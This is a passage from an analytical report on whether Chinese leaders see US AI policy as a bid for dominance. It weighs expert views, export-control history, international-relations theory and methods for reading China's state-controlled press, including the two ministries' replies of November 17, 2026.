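American evidence supports part of this case. Chan (2026) told a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that China had added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American AI leaders were warning of an energy bottleneck. Chan also testified that Chinese models had passed American ones in total downloads on platforms such as Hugging Face, where developers share models.

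The American lead in computing power is evidence against the claim that hegemony is out of reach. Chan said that the United States would have the decisive advantage if computing power and the race to artificial general intelligence were all that mattered. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend just over $53 billion across three years. Luo puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at 75% and China's at 15%. Hegemony is therefore out of reach only if energy, adoption and industry matter enough to offset a very large lead in computing.

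Some of Di's evidence is also outdated. Di wrote that certain firms had found AI-written code less efficient than code their programmers wrote, but by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading American laboratories. The crash Di predicted had not happened either, though the forecast runs to 2030.

Several of these experts expect other countries to be reluctant to help Washington. Yan expects Japan, India and Britain to remain closer to the United States than to China in 2035 but to become less willing to help contain China. East View Press quotes Li as saying that attempts to block technological exchange have little support inside or outside the United States. Li thinks this is why some Americans have turned to portraying Chinese AI as a security threat.

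Li's confidence did not last. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. It gave access only to selected governments and companies. Two months later, Li (2026) wrote in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* that such models solidified technological hegemony and gave the leaders "a near-monopolistic form of digital sovereignty". Li called the restricted release an "exclusive AI club" and an attempt to preserve a lead through monopoly.

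Anthropic explained the restriction as a precaution against misuse. A cautious company might well have done the same whether or not its government wanted dominance, so the decision is weak evidence about American aims. The change in Li's estimate of what American AI could do matters more. Experts who are calm because they think hegemony is unattainable have little reason to stay calm if they change their minds.

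### Bounded rivalry

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), wants cooperation that does not require trust in American intentions. *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports a widespread Chinese belief that Washington uses security arguments to hide an intent to contain China's development. Xiao draws on Herz's security dilemma to argue that abandoning cooperation out of fear would leave both countries less safe.

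According to Xiao, Western governments tend to think rules and transparency can build trust, while Beijing more often treats trust as a condition for cooperating. If Beijing held to that, it would refuse most talks on AI. Xiao thinks the risks of AI justify an exception for narrow technical matters, such as exchanging information about system failures, agreeing on basic safety principles for high-risk uses and keeping a channel open in a crisis.

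Xiao's August 2026 article in *Foreign Policy*, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, described what looks like the start of a spiral. Washington had restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and connected power inverters on cybersecurity grounds. China's national vulnerability database had reported a "backdoor" in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba had banned its staff from using the model. Xiao criticised Washington for seeking talks on shared risks while expanding sanctions, and Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda for them. Xiao proposed that the two sides avoid new restrictions just before a meeting, name emergency contacts for AI incidents and set up a joint technical working group.

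Scholars in this strand disagree about where cooperation should start. In *China and the United States Should Manage AI Competition*, Zhao (2026), who teaches at Fudan, suggests dividing AI into basic research, commercial applications and sensitive military uses. Zhao includes nuclear command and biosecurity among the subjects for deeper official communication. In the Tsinghua collection, Sun Chenghao of CISS is more cautious about military talks. Sun would first ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle Xi and Biden agreed on in 2024, that humans must control nuclear weapons, and considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Cai does not expect early cooperation on advanced chips, training data or the core capabilities of models.

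CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks along these lines since October 2019. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a meeting in Dubai where more than 30 participants worked through specific cases and compared their understanding of "loss of control". Former vice foreign minister Fu Ying has addressed who would represent China in such work. China-US Focus reports that Fu considers the government-backed Chinese AI Safety and Development Network equivalent to other countries' AI safety institutes.

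The official counterpart of this view is the phrase "constructive strategic stability". CISS's *Da Wei Publishes Article in Contemporary International Relations* (2026) recounts that Xi proposed the phrase to Trump on May 14, 2026, and that the White House later confirmed it as a description of the relationship. Ambassador Xie Feng used it again at a dinner in New York in November. According to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), Xie called on both sides to make cooperation the main theme and manage their differences properly, and quoted Mao's line that the future is bright but the road is winding. At the same dinner, Bessent said Washington wanted channels for reporting AI risks and an exchange of standards for testing models, which is close to what Xiao had proposed.

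Chinese officials long resisted Washington's framing of the relationship as competition. The newsletter Pekingnology (2026), in its introduction to an interview with Jia Min, notes that Beijing now acknowledges competition more openly, as something limited and distinct from confrontation. Chinese officials also say that China's national rejuvenation and Trump's effort to "make America great again" can proceed in parallel. China's leaders would have less reason to talk this way if they were convinced that Washington meant to leave them defenceless, although they might do so to gain time.

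China and the United States mean different things by "strategic stability". World Peace Forum's *Beyond Bilateral Rivalry* reports that Sun Yun of the Stimson Center in Washington sees China as emphasising cooperation and the United States as prioritising risk management and crisis prevention. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu calls the result of the May summit "a mutually useful ambiguity" and asks whether the phrase "strategic stability" will restrain the rivalry or conceal it.

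### Disagreements of fact and of emphasis

Some of these experts dispute the factual claims behind the dominance view. Cai describes competing interests rather than the single design that the dominance view assumes. Di denied that any country could hold an unchallengeable lead, as did Li before Mythos. Wu believes that Washington adjusts its policy when China resists. Later events can support or weaken each of these claims.

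Other experts accept most of the dominance view's description of American policy but recommend a different response. *前沿大模型差距仅2.7%!中美AI竞争已并跑* (Shen and Dong, 2026) says the AI Action Plan seeks to preserve an "absolute" American lead, yet it calls for healthy competition and practical cooperation. Xiao reports the belief in containment without rebutting it. Neither text gives Beijing much reason to think better of American aims, so people who agree with them could come to accept the dominance view just by losing hope in talks.

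If Chinese leaders shared one of these views, their choices would reflect it. The experts made only some of the predictions below, and the rest follow from their arguments.

| View of the United States | What Beijing would be expected to do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary rivalry | Answer American measures in proportion, bargain over trade, and court American companies that want Chinese customers |
| Hegemony out of reach | Avoid a crash programme, expand energy and industrial uses of AI, and spread free Chinese models abroad |
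| Bounded rivalry | Keep talking during disputes and protect work on AI safety from quarrels over trade and sanctions |
| Dominance bid | Treat catching up as an emergency, guard its laboratories from foreign scrutiny, and prepare ways to disable American projects |

Chinese investment in domestic chips is consistent with every reading, because even in ordinary competition China would want a supply that Washington cannot cut off. Beijing's behaviour towards the official AI dialogue is slightly more informative. In its October 2026 response, the commerce ministry protested against sanctions but also appealed for the dialogue to be used, as one would expect from a government that believed the rivalry was bounded. A government that feared American dominance could also have reasons to keep talking, such as learning more about American projects.

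## The view that Beijing's conduct does not depend on American measures

Many American analysts and officials think Beijing's reading of the American buildup matters little. They argue that China's leaders chose technological self-reliance and military AI well before the chip controls, and would pursue first place even if they were sure Washington meant no harm. On this view, Chinese complaints about hegemony are bargaining or propaganda rather than signs of fear, and American restraint would not change Chinese policy.

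The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, made this case in *Why Export Controls Work* (September 2025). The paper quotes Xi Jinping's order to keep core technologies in Chinese hands and argues that this policy predates the American chip controls and was not a reaction to Washington. It adds that Beijing "will pocket any export control relaxation", meaning China would take the benefit and give nothing in return.

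FDD, a think tank, campaigns on this issue as well as studying it. *Secure Line Readout* (2026), from its advocacy arm, FDD Action, describes a briefing held before Trump's trip to Beijing. At the briefing, Craig Singleton, a former American diplomat who directs FDD's China programme, warned against using export controls as a bargaining chip.

### Chinese technology policy before the 2022 controls

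The sceptics rely heavily on when Beijing's policy began. The Congressional Research Service (2023) traces it to a science and technology plan for 2006–2020, which called for Chinese companies to lead more assertive efforts to acquire foreign technology. In 2014 Beijing set up a national fund that has since put billions of dollars into chip factories, equipment makers and designers. According to *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), Beijing also set out that year to lead every major part of the chip industry by 2030.

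The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the industrial plan *Made in China 2025* in 2015. The plan described the country's core technologies as "highly dependent on foreign countries" and aimed to make China the leader of global manufacturing by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. It mentioned national security and defence equipment, but its opening pages focused on rising labour costs, slowing exports, and competition from both rich countries that were reindustrialising and poorer ones that were catching up.

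In July 2017, the State Council issued a plan specifically for AI, the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The State Council also wanted a first-mover advantage.

The 2017 plan also called for military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology and resources between the armed forces and civilian companies and universities. Research in each sector was to be applied in the other, and AI was to strengthen national defence. China's leaders had therefore joined commercial and military AI in a single programme five years before the October 2022 controls.

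Tan, Dallas and colleagues (2025), in *Driven to Self-Reliance*, find that Xi's first speeches on technology as party leader already stressed homegrown innovation and control of core technology. But those speeches also favoured openness. In March 2013 Xi urged officials to expand exchanges with foreign scientists and to use foreign as well as domestic resources.

This record shows that China's drive for its own chips and AI began before the 2022 controls. It is weaker evidence of why China wanted them, since either fear or ambition could lead it to want domestic chips.

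### Domestic reasons for wanting first place

Sceptics also point to motives that have nothing to do with Washington. In *Winning the Defining Contest*, Williams (2025), then a researcher at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, gives three reasons for Xi's technology drive, only the last of which depends on what the United States might do. Xi wants a central place for China in the world economy, protection for the Communist Party against economic trouble, and self-sufficiency in case of American restrictions.

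Local governments sustain China's technology drive for reasons of their own. Williams reports that local authorities supplied two-thirds of the country's science and technology funding in 2022. The city of Hefei began moving its resources into high-tech manufacturing in 2008 and now runs 12 government-backed venture funds. Even Moutai, a liquor company controlled by Guizhou province, has set up funds to invest in semiconductors and biotechnology. Officials who hope to win promotion by attracting a chip factory have a reason to pursue one whether or not they fear the United States.

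China has also pursued self-reliance in industries that Washington was not trying to deny it. *Testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2022), by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that Beijing trades freely in an industry such as solar panels until it has capable domestic suppliers, then restricts foreign competitors. ITIF concluded, six months before the October 2022 controls, that China, not the United States, was seeking to decouple in advanced technology. *Beyond Decoupling*, by CSIS, another Washington think tank, agrees that the push to separate the two economies "is not a unilateral U.S. decision".

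*China's Brute Force Economics* (2022) argues that Beijing uses subsidies, forced technology transfer, espionage and economic coercion to win a dominant share of world markets in strategic industries.

Evidence of this kind supports the claim that China would have built up its technology industries anyway, but it is weaker evidence that China wants to leave other countries unable to defend themselves. A Chinese plan to lead the world by 2030 calls for the same caution as the White House's slogans about dominance.

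### Greedy states and insecure states

The sceptics' argument has a basis in international relations theory. In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (1992), the political scientist Charles Glaser distinguishes states that want only security from "greedy" states, which want more than security requires. He classifies states by their motive for expanding and prefers these terms to "status quo" and "expansionist" because a state that wants only security may still start a war or seize territory to get it.

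A state can be both greedy and insecure. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Fear Factor* (2024), Glaser calls such states "mixed" and thinks America's main rivals are probably among them.

| Kind of state | Likely effect of restraint by its rival | Policy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure but not greedy | Calms its fears | Defensive weapons, restraint and arms agreements |
| Greedy and secure | Rewards it and invites further demands | Deterrence and economic pressure |
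| Greedy and insecure | Calms its fears but may tempt it | Deterrence that threatens it as little as possible |

FDD's claim that Beijing would take any concession and give nothing in return fits a state that is greedy and secure. If China already knows that the United States has no hostile aims toward it, it would learn nothing new about American aims from an offer to relax chip controls. It would learn only that Washington was less determined than it had seemed, and it would get better chips. This is the reasoning of the deterrence model, which, Glaser notes, assumes that the adversary understands the other side to be harmless. The charge that Chinese complaints are insincere depends on the same assumption.

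Some of the sceptics' own evidence suggests that Beijing feels insecure. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology favours strict controls. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026), he accuses China of using advanced American chips while building an industry to replace them. But he also writes that China knows Washington could cut off its access at any time, and that a temporary pause would not change this expectation. Expecting to lose its supply gives Beijing a security motive for replacing it, whatever else it wants.

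Beijing has also been slow to accept the chips Washington has offered. FDD reports that after Trump authorised sales of Nvidia's H20 chips in August 2025, Chinese officials and state media warned against relying on American chips. According to Bresnick, Beijing had still not approved imports of the more powerful H200 by June 2026. A state that wanted to exploit American concessions might have bought as many chips as it could. Beijing's hesitation could reflect fear of dependence or a wish to protect Chinese chipmakers, so it does not settle whether its conduct depends on American measures.

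Glaser's discussion of Taiwan shows why the label is hard to apply. China sees unification as a matter of its own security, while the United States rejects the use of force to achieve it. Glaser therefore calls Taiwan a dispute over the status quo rather than a security dilemma in the strict sense. Even purely defensive American weapons would alarm Beijing, because they would make the island harder to coerce. An American who sees the Chinese claim as greed and a Chinese official who sees it as security would draw opposite conclusions from the same Chinese military programme.

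If China is a mixed state, both greedy and fearful, then American restraint alone would be risky, as the sceptics argue. But it would still be a mistake to ignore how Beijing sees American measures, because fear would make a greedy state harder to deter.

### How American actions accelerated Chinese policy

Spiral theorists reply that a programme can begin before a threat appears and still speed up because of it. *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, from APLN, a network of security specialists in the Asia-Pacific, urges Americans to ask how far each unwelcome Chinese move is a response to something the United States did.

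Tan and colleagues looked for such responses in 482,220 articles on science and technology, published from 2005 to 2021 in Chinese official newspapers, some written for the public and others for party officials or soldiers. They measured how often two groups of terms appeared each month, one about network and data security and the other about self-reliance and "chokepoints", technologies whose foreign suppliers could cut China off.

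The two groups rose at different times. Language about network security jumped after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, began revealing how American technology companies helped their government spy abroad. Language about chokepoints and self-reliance jumped in April 2018, when the United States threatened the survival of the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE by barring it from buying American chips because it had broken an agreement over sanctions violations. This second kind of language jumped again in May 2019, when Washington put Huawei on the Entity List.

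Chinese institutions changed as well. In 2014 Xi took charge of a new leading group on network security. After the action against ZTE, party and government documents mentioned chokepoints far more often, even in fields far from chips, such as seeds and farm machinery. In a 2021 budget resolution, the national legislature called for vigorous funding of scientific self-reliance, especially for chokepoint technologies. China also adopted an export control law and three measures against foreign sanctions in 2020 and 2021. Tan and colleagues argue that Beijing would have done this earlier if it had expected such American pressure.

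The study also tests whether Xi's rise explains the change. Xi became party leader in November 2012, but the newspapers' language did not shift then. His speeches began to stress network security only in August 2013, during the Snowden revelations. Still, Tan and colleagues think Xi's ambition to make China a technological power reinforced the later turn towards self-reliance.

These findings weaken the sceptics' chronology. The 2014 chip fund, *Made in China 2025* and the AI plan all came after Snowden, although Tan and colleagues do not show that the revelations caused them. The AI plan also appeared as Washington was preparing to tighten its scrutiny of foreign investment in AI, according to SHINE's Shanghai report *China eyes AI leadership globally*. FDD cites the 2021–2025 five-year plan as evidence that China's chip drive came first, but ZTE and Huawei had already lost access to American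 technology by then. The 2006 plan most clearly predates all these events, and Tan and colleagues describe Chinese policy in that period as relying on foreign partners to build domestic skills.

The newspaper study is limited because official newspapers print what leaders want officials and the public to hear, which may differ from what leaders believe. A government that already wanted self-reliance could have used ZTE's troubles to justify it. Tan and colleagues accept part of this point. Before 2018, the commerce and foreign ministries tended to favour openness, while the military and the main planning agency worried more about security. The researchers cannot tell whether the American actions changed minds or merely helped one side defeat the other, but in either case Chinese policy depended on what Washington did.

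Chan reaches a similar conclusion about chips. He told Congress that China's efforts go back decades but that two waves of American action "kicked" them "into high gear". The first Trump administration stopped Huawei from having its chips made by the Taiwanese company TSMC and blocked sales to China of the most advanced chipmaking machines. The Biden administration then imposed the controls of 2022 and 2023. Chan's figures show how far the industry has moved:

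- Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023. By 2025 Chinese suppliers had 41%, and Huawei accounted for about half of their sales.
- Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and its Chinese rival Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000.
- Chinese factories aim to raise their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years.

These numbers do not isolate the effect of American policy, because nobody can observe how much China would have invested without the controls. The controls also removed Nvidia's best products from the Chinese market, so Chinese suppliers would have gained a larger share even without trying harder. The production figures for 2026 are plans, and Bresnick reports that Huawei's 750,000 chips would provide less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce.

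Controls can also increase China's effort while reducing its output. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* argues that restrictions on chipmaking tools set China back years, whereas restrictions on chips "only accelerated" its efforts. FDD stresses what Chinese companies still cannot make, and Tan and colleagues measure how urgently the state wants them to make it, so both can be right.

Bresnick offers the sceptics a more defensible position. He argues that strict controls would now add little to China's drive for self-sufficiency, which is already under way. If he is right, American measures may have helped to push China towards self-sufficiency, but lifting them would not reverse the drive. A spiral theorist could accept this and still warn against new measures in areas where Chinese policy is not yet settled.

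### Where the three views part

The sceptics' view is partly compatible with the other two. Chinese leaders might sincerely believe that Washington seeks dominance and still follow much the same industrial policy if they stopped believing it. But the three views still differ on four questions that evidence can help answer.

| Question | Washington seeks dominance | Washington is competing | Beijing would act the same anyway |
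|---|---|---|---|
| Are Beijing's public complaints sincere? | Yes, they express real fear. | Partly. Officials resent containment but expect to bargain. | Mostly not. They serve to win concessions and foreign support. |
| Can Beijing tell competitive American measures from a dominance bid? | The breadth of the measures gives the bid away. | To some extent, by looking at company profits and American politics. | It hardly matters, because Beijing has its own reasons to act. |
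| Do Beijing's responses look defensive? | Yes, they protect China against being cut off or disarmed. | Mostly, and they stay in proportion. | No, they go beyond what China's safety requires. |
| Does Beijing think decisive superiority in AI is attainable? | Yes, so an American lead is an urgent danger. | Many Chinese experts doubt that any country can keep such a lead. | Perhaps, and if so Beijing wants it for itself. |

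## How far public Chinese sources show what leaders believe

Most of what outsiders know about how Chinese leaders see American AI policy comes from speeches, documents and newspapers that the Communist Party controls. Because someone in authority decides what can appear, these sources are poor evidence of the facts but useful evidence of policy. Analysts have methods for inferring the purpose of such a text, but it is harder to tell whether the leaders believe what it says. The sceptics' claim that Beijing's complaints are bargaining or propaganda depends on what the leaders believe.

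### Reading a controlled press

The former CIA analyst Alice Miller describes the standard method in *Valedictory*. Analysts of Nazi propaganda developed it during the Second World War, and others adapted it to the Soviet Union and China. Miller takes its three premises from the political scientist Alexander George: a regime uses its media as a tool of policy, coordinates what they publish to suit its goals, and reviews their content centrally. If these premises hold, political decisions govern editorial ones, and an analyst can infer the political decisions from the text. Even a false editorial shows what the leadership wanted readers to think.

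Chinese media have changed a great deal since analysts first used the method on them. Many newspapers now have to sell copies, and scholars argue in print about foreign policy. Miller thinks the method still works for official newspapers and television news, which the party continues to control closely.

According to a 2017 essay in the online magazine ChinaFile, official media show the party line and changes in it, but probably do not reveal what individual leaders think. Leaders now rarely speak without a script, and party newspapers no longer carry their disputes. Early in Xi Jinping's rule, many observers took him for a market reformer because of his speeches and an ambitious programme in 2013. But he then oversaw cautious reform of state companies and favoured state-led industrial policy. The public record fits three explanations: he was sincere but too weak to carry out the reforms,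 he was voicing his colleagues' consensus, or his own views were contradictory.

### The ladder of authority

The weight a Chinese text deserves depends first on who issued it. Godwin and Miller (2013), in *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, rank three kinds of text separately: leaders' statements, official protests, and commentary in People's Daily, the party's main newspaper. Among official protests, a statement in the name of the government ranks highest, followed by a foreign ministry statement, a statement by the ministry's spokesperson, and an answer at a routine press briefing. People's Daily is the only newspaper that publishes commentary on behalf of the party's Central Committee, and it does so only in certain formats, chiefly editorials and "commentator articles".

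Swaine (2021), in *Chinese Views of U.S. Decline*, uses three broader classes: authoritative, semi-authoritative and non-authoritative. The ranking below combines the two schemes, so its order is approximate at the boundaries between different kinds of text.

| Source | Usual class | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches by top leaders, including to Politburo study sessions | Authoritative | The text may appear months or years later. |
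| Party and government documents | Authoritative | They give the agreed policy and leave out the argument that produced it. |
| People's Daily editorials and commentator articles | Authoritative | Most other articles in the paper do not speak for the party. |
| Ministry statements and spokespeople's answers | Authoritative | Answers at routine briefings rank lowest. |
| People's Daily commentaries under institutional pen names | Disputed | The best known is Zhong Sheng, which sounds like "voice of China". |
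| Articles in Qiushi (the party's theoretical journal) and PLA Daily (the armed forces' newspaper) | Varies | The rank depends on the author and the format. |
| Global Times | Non-authoritative | It is a commercial paper, although People's Daily owns it. |
| Scholars | Non-authoritative | They may advise leaders, or may be trying to attract their attention. |
| Nationalist bloggers | Non-authoritative | They show public moods and what censors tolerate. |

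Specialists disagree about how to classify Chinese sources of intermediate authority. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) reports that Swaine first called Zhong Sheng articles "quasi-authoritative" but later placed them, at best, among the more prominent non-authoritative sources.

How much a Qiushi article shows about leaders' beliefs depends on who wrote it as well as on the journal's standing. On June 1, 2026, Qiushi printed a speech on future industries that Xi had given to a Politburo study session on January 30, according to SinoInsider's *What a Qiushi piece on developing future industries says about Xi’s ambitions*. That speech belongs in the highest rank of evidence, above a professor's article in the same journal. Qiushi's November 2026 essay on the dangers of advanced AI also has to be judged partly by who wrote it.

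Most of the Chinese experts who see the rivalry as ordinary or limited are scholars, so their work shows which opinions are permitted and perhaps which advice reaches officials. The commerce ministry's accusations of "hegemony" are more authoritative, but they show what the government wanted to tell Washington, not how much its leaders feared American AI.

Less authoritative sources can still be useful. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project that early commentary in outlets such as Global Times indicates domestic pressure on the government, though the government is allowing this pressure. It also shows the limits of acceptable debate, especially when censors delete an article afterwards.

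### Five tests for a Chinese text

An analyst who has placed a text on the ladder can then ask five questions about it:

1. **Who is the audience?** A warning to Washington may be meant to improve a bargaining position, and a speech to party members may be meant to raise morale. Neither has to match what the speaker would say in private.
2. **Do the Chinese and English versions differ?** They did in September, when Xinhua's English report dropped the commerce ministry's line about only America winning.
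3. **Has a set formula changed?** For years officials listed the "four modernizations" in the order agriculture, industry, science and technology, and defence. In February 1981 Chinese media suddenly put industry first and kept it there. Miller concludes that the change was deliberate, although nobody explained it.
4. **Do internal texts say the same?** China has long had a separate system of restricted publications for officials and specialists. Miller thinks these helped leaders make decisions by presenting competing views, while public media announced the result. Outsiders see only a fraction of them.
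5. **Do money and orders follow?** An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence website, applies this test to Taiwan. Officials often call unification imperative, but the best evidence of a coming attack would be signs that the government had put unification ahead of its other goals.

The fifth test is also limited, because people can act alike for different reasons. ChinaFile compares leaders to three men standing behind closed boxes. Two lift their boxes, and the third grips his but doesn't lift it. He may be weaker, his box may be heavier or contain a bomb, or he may never have meant to lift it. A Chinese decision not to retaliate against an American measure could have the same range of explanations.

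Before China attacked Vietnam in 1979, its public warnings came from increasingly authoritative sources and became sharper. In July 1978, officials in two border regions protested that Vietnam was driving ethnic Chinese across the border. A vice foreign minister took up the border incidents in August, and the foreign ministry began protesting in its own name in late October. On November 10, a week after Vietnam signed a security treaty with the Soviet Union, People's Daily asked Hanoi in an editorial, "How far will you go?" On December 25, as Vietnam invaded Cambodia, the newspaper warned Hanoi in another editorial not to complain later that China had given no clear warning. Chinese troops attacked on February 17, 1979.

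Godwin and Miller conclude that the November editorial signalled that China was ready to use force, and that the December editorial signalled that it had decided to. They knew how the crisis had ended, which makes such signals easier to interpret. They also report that Chinese warnings to Taiwan reached the highest levels in 1999, but China did not attack. High-level, harshly worded warnings are therefore better evidence of how seriously Beijing takes a dispute than of what it will do.

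Harsh wording means little unless the reader knows the rank of its source. Godwin and Miller note that low-level commentators often use the same threatening phrases as the leadership, and advise analysts to look at the "authority of the source, not the themes themselves".

### Common errors

Foreign reporters often mistake opinions that Beijing permits for its policy. After President-elect Donald Trump spoke by telephone with Taiwan's president in December 2016, the Guardian ran a headline about Chinese state media urging plans to take the island by force, based on an editorial in Global Times. Calling that paper "state media" is accurate, but it makes a commercial newspaper's opinion look like a government warning. Reporters could easily make the same mistake with Victor Gao's remark about AI dominance.

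Selective translation can mislead even when every quotation is genuine. In 2021 a translator could have made it seem that China thought the United States was in decline by quoting only commentators who wrote about American "hegemonic anxiety". Quoting only senior officials, one of whom said the United States was "definitely not on the decline", would have given the opposite impression. Swaine found both kinds of statement in the same period.

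Analysts also go wrong when they treat silence as agreement. A week before Trump's first inauguration, censors told Chinese media to use only Xinhua's reports on relations with the United States and banned unauthorised criticism of Trump, according to a leaked instruction published by the website China Digital Times. Such leaks are hard to authenticate, but if this one is genuine, newspapers held back that week because they were ordered to, and their restraint is not evidence of approval of Trump.

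Finally, analysts can project their own fears onto a text. The Quincy Institute's *Threat Inflation and the Chinese Military* argues that many American assessments of China seem to come from "narrow political, ideological, or emotional impulses" rather than a search for truth. A reader who expects aggression will find it in any angry Chinese statement. Hopes can also distort a reading. A commentary from the Hudson Institute, a conservative Washington think tank, interpreted Beijing's loud complaints before Trump's 2026 visit as "a symptom of constraint", which treats angrier statements as evidence of a weaker China.

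Chinese analysts make the same kind of mistake about the United States. Czin and Matthias found in *Occidental Fall* that Chinese commentators treated American leadership of alliances as a sign of a fading hegemon's anxiety, and American withdrawal from the world as further proof of decline. Since they read both as decline, neither could have changed their minds. ChinaFile recommends that analysts write down their assumptions and ask what other conclusions the same facts could support.

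### A private speech that became public

The surest way to check these inferences is to compare them with private records. After the Second World War, George compared wartime analysts' conclusions with Joseph Goebbels's diary and other captured German documents. Nobody can yet do this for Xi's leadership, but one of his speeches allows a partial check.

Swaine looked for the slogan "the East is rising and the West is declining" in Chinese sources to test whether Chinese policy rested on a conviction that the United States was in decline, as many foreign observers believed in 2021. He found no authoritative source that used the slogan and no public text that clearly quoted Xi saying it, though he added that Xi might have used it in internal meetings. Scholars used it freely, as did some semi-authoritative writers, who linked it to Xi's own phrase "great changes unseen in a century".

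In an internal speech to new members of the Central Committee in 2023, Xi described a "stark contrast" between the rise of the East and the decline of the West. Qiushi published the speech only in January 2025. Czin and Matthias call it the most authoritative public evidence that the leadership sees the West as declining.

The speech supports Swaine's caution about silence, because Xi's internal language went further than what the public could read at the time. It also suggests that lower-ranking writers can be a better guide to leaders' thinking than careful official denials. Counting how often the slogan appeared would have misled an analyst, because it became rarer in academic journals after 2021 even though Xi was using it himself.

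Even so, the speech does not settle what Xi privately believes. He gave it two years after Swaine wrote, to an audience he apparently wanted to motivate, and the party later chose to publish it. The Asia Society's *How Does Beijing Read U.S. Power* still says it is uncertain whether he believes in permanent American decline or uses the idea to strengthen the party's legitimacy.

If Xi did believe that America was declining, the belief did not make China more confrontational, although several American analysts suggested around 2021 that it would. Czin and Matthias find that Chinese policy towards Washington was mostly reactive until late 2025. They suggest that leaders who thought time was on their side saw no reason to provoke a country that was still dangerous. Similarly, even if analysts could prove that Xi thinks Washington is seeking dominance in AI, they could not infer his policy from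 that, because the belief could lead him to rush, to wait or to negotiate.

### Two replies on November 17, 2026

On November 17, 2026, China's foreign and commerce ministries both responded to an American rule on chips in overseas data centres. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied at a regular briefing, and the Ministry of Commerce published a written answer in Chinese. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports Guo's reply in English, and Sputnik's *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026) gives part of it in Chinese.

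| Part of the reply | Foreign ministry | Commerce ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Main charge | Washington has overstretched national security and abused export controls. | The same |
| Interference | In trade and in scientific and technological cooperation between China and other countries | In trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries |
| Label for American conduct | "Economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction" | None |
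| Agreement breached | Common understandings between "the two sides" | The important consensus of the two heads of state |
| Harm | To Chinese companies' rights and to global supply chains | To market rules, the international trading order and the global chip supply chain |
| Formal protest | None reported | Strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition |
| Way out | None reported | Return to settling differences through consultation |
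| Warning | China will take "necessary measures" to protect its legitimate rights and interests. | If Washington persists, China will take "countermeasures" to protect its sovereignty, security and development interests. |

The main charge is a stock phrase. Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, had used it five days earlier when a reporter asked about a Chinese university said to have bought restricted Nvidia chips. According to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretning national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026), Mao also said she was unaware of the case. Since officials can use the phrase about a case they say they don't know, it is weak evidence of what they think about a new rule.

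Some apparent differences come from translation. The commerce ministry wrote 泛化国家安全概念, which Xinhua usually translates as "overstretching the concept of national security". Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) uses "generalized" instead. A reader comparing only the English reports might think the two ministries had made different accusations. The Global Times headline also presents "firm countermeasures" as unconditional, although the article keeps the ministry's "if".

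The two ministries' warnings differ in Chinese. The commerce ministry's 反制措施 (countermeasures) means retaliation, conditional on what Washington does next. The foreign ministry's 必要措施 (necessary measures) is unconditional but could mean anything from a diplomatic complaint to new export restrictions. The commerce ministry also invoked national sovereignty and security, which is stronger language than a defence of legitimate rights.

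An analyst may conclude that the ministries followed a common line, since they made the same main charge on the same day and both accused Washington of breaking an understanding. The commerce ministry also appealed to the two leaders' consensus and offered consultation, which suggests that Beijing still wanted to bargain. The timing fits this reading, since the warning came days before Xi and Trump were due to meet (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*).

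The differences between the two responses are weak evidence that the ministries disagree. Godwin and Miller point out that Beijing often answers through the institution that corresponds to the foreign one, and the rule came from the American Commerce Department. China's commerce ministry also administers export controls, so it is the natural body to threaten them. The foreign ministry answered at a routine briefing, which is the lowest rank of official protest. The commerce ministry's written reply is closest to a spokesperson's statement, which ranks one step higher, but neither response shows that Xi chose the words.

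The replies also do not show whether Chinese leaders think the United States is seeking dominance. As published, neither used the word "hegemony", which the commerce ministry had used in July and September. Both could have been written by officials who saw the rule as protectionism, or by officials who feared an American bid for dominance but did not want to spoil a summit. The replies are about equally likely under either view, so they should barely change anyone's estimate of which one leaders hold.

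The rule took effect two days later. The commerce ministry had not said what would count as persisting or set a deadline for Washington to change course, so it could retaliate, wait or let the threat lapse without contradicting itself.

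## What China's responses to export controls reveal

Beijing's actions since 2022 are better evidence of its priorities than its statements, although one action can serve several purposes. A threat like the one the commerce ministry made on November 17 does China little harm until the government has to carry it out, but countermeasures hurt Chinese companies. When Beijing stops a mineral export, Chinese producers lose sales and foreign buyers look for other suppliers. When it turns away American chips, Chinese developers have less computing power.

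Chinese leaders may fear American domination and be trying to protect the country from it. They may be bargaining for relief from tariffs and export controls. Or they may be using American restrictions as cover for an industrial policy that helps Chinese companies. All three could be true at once, but they lead to different expectations about when a measure begins, whom it hurts and what ends it.

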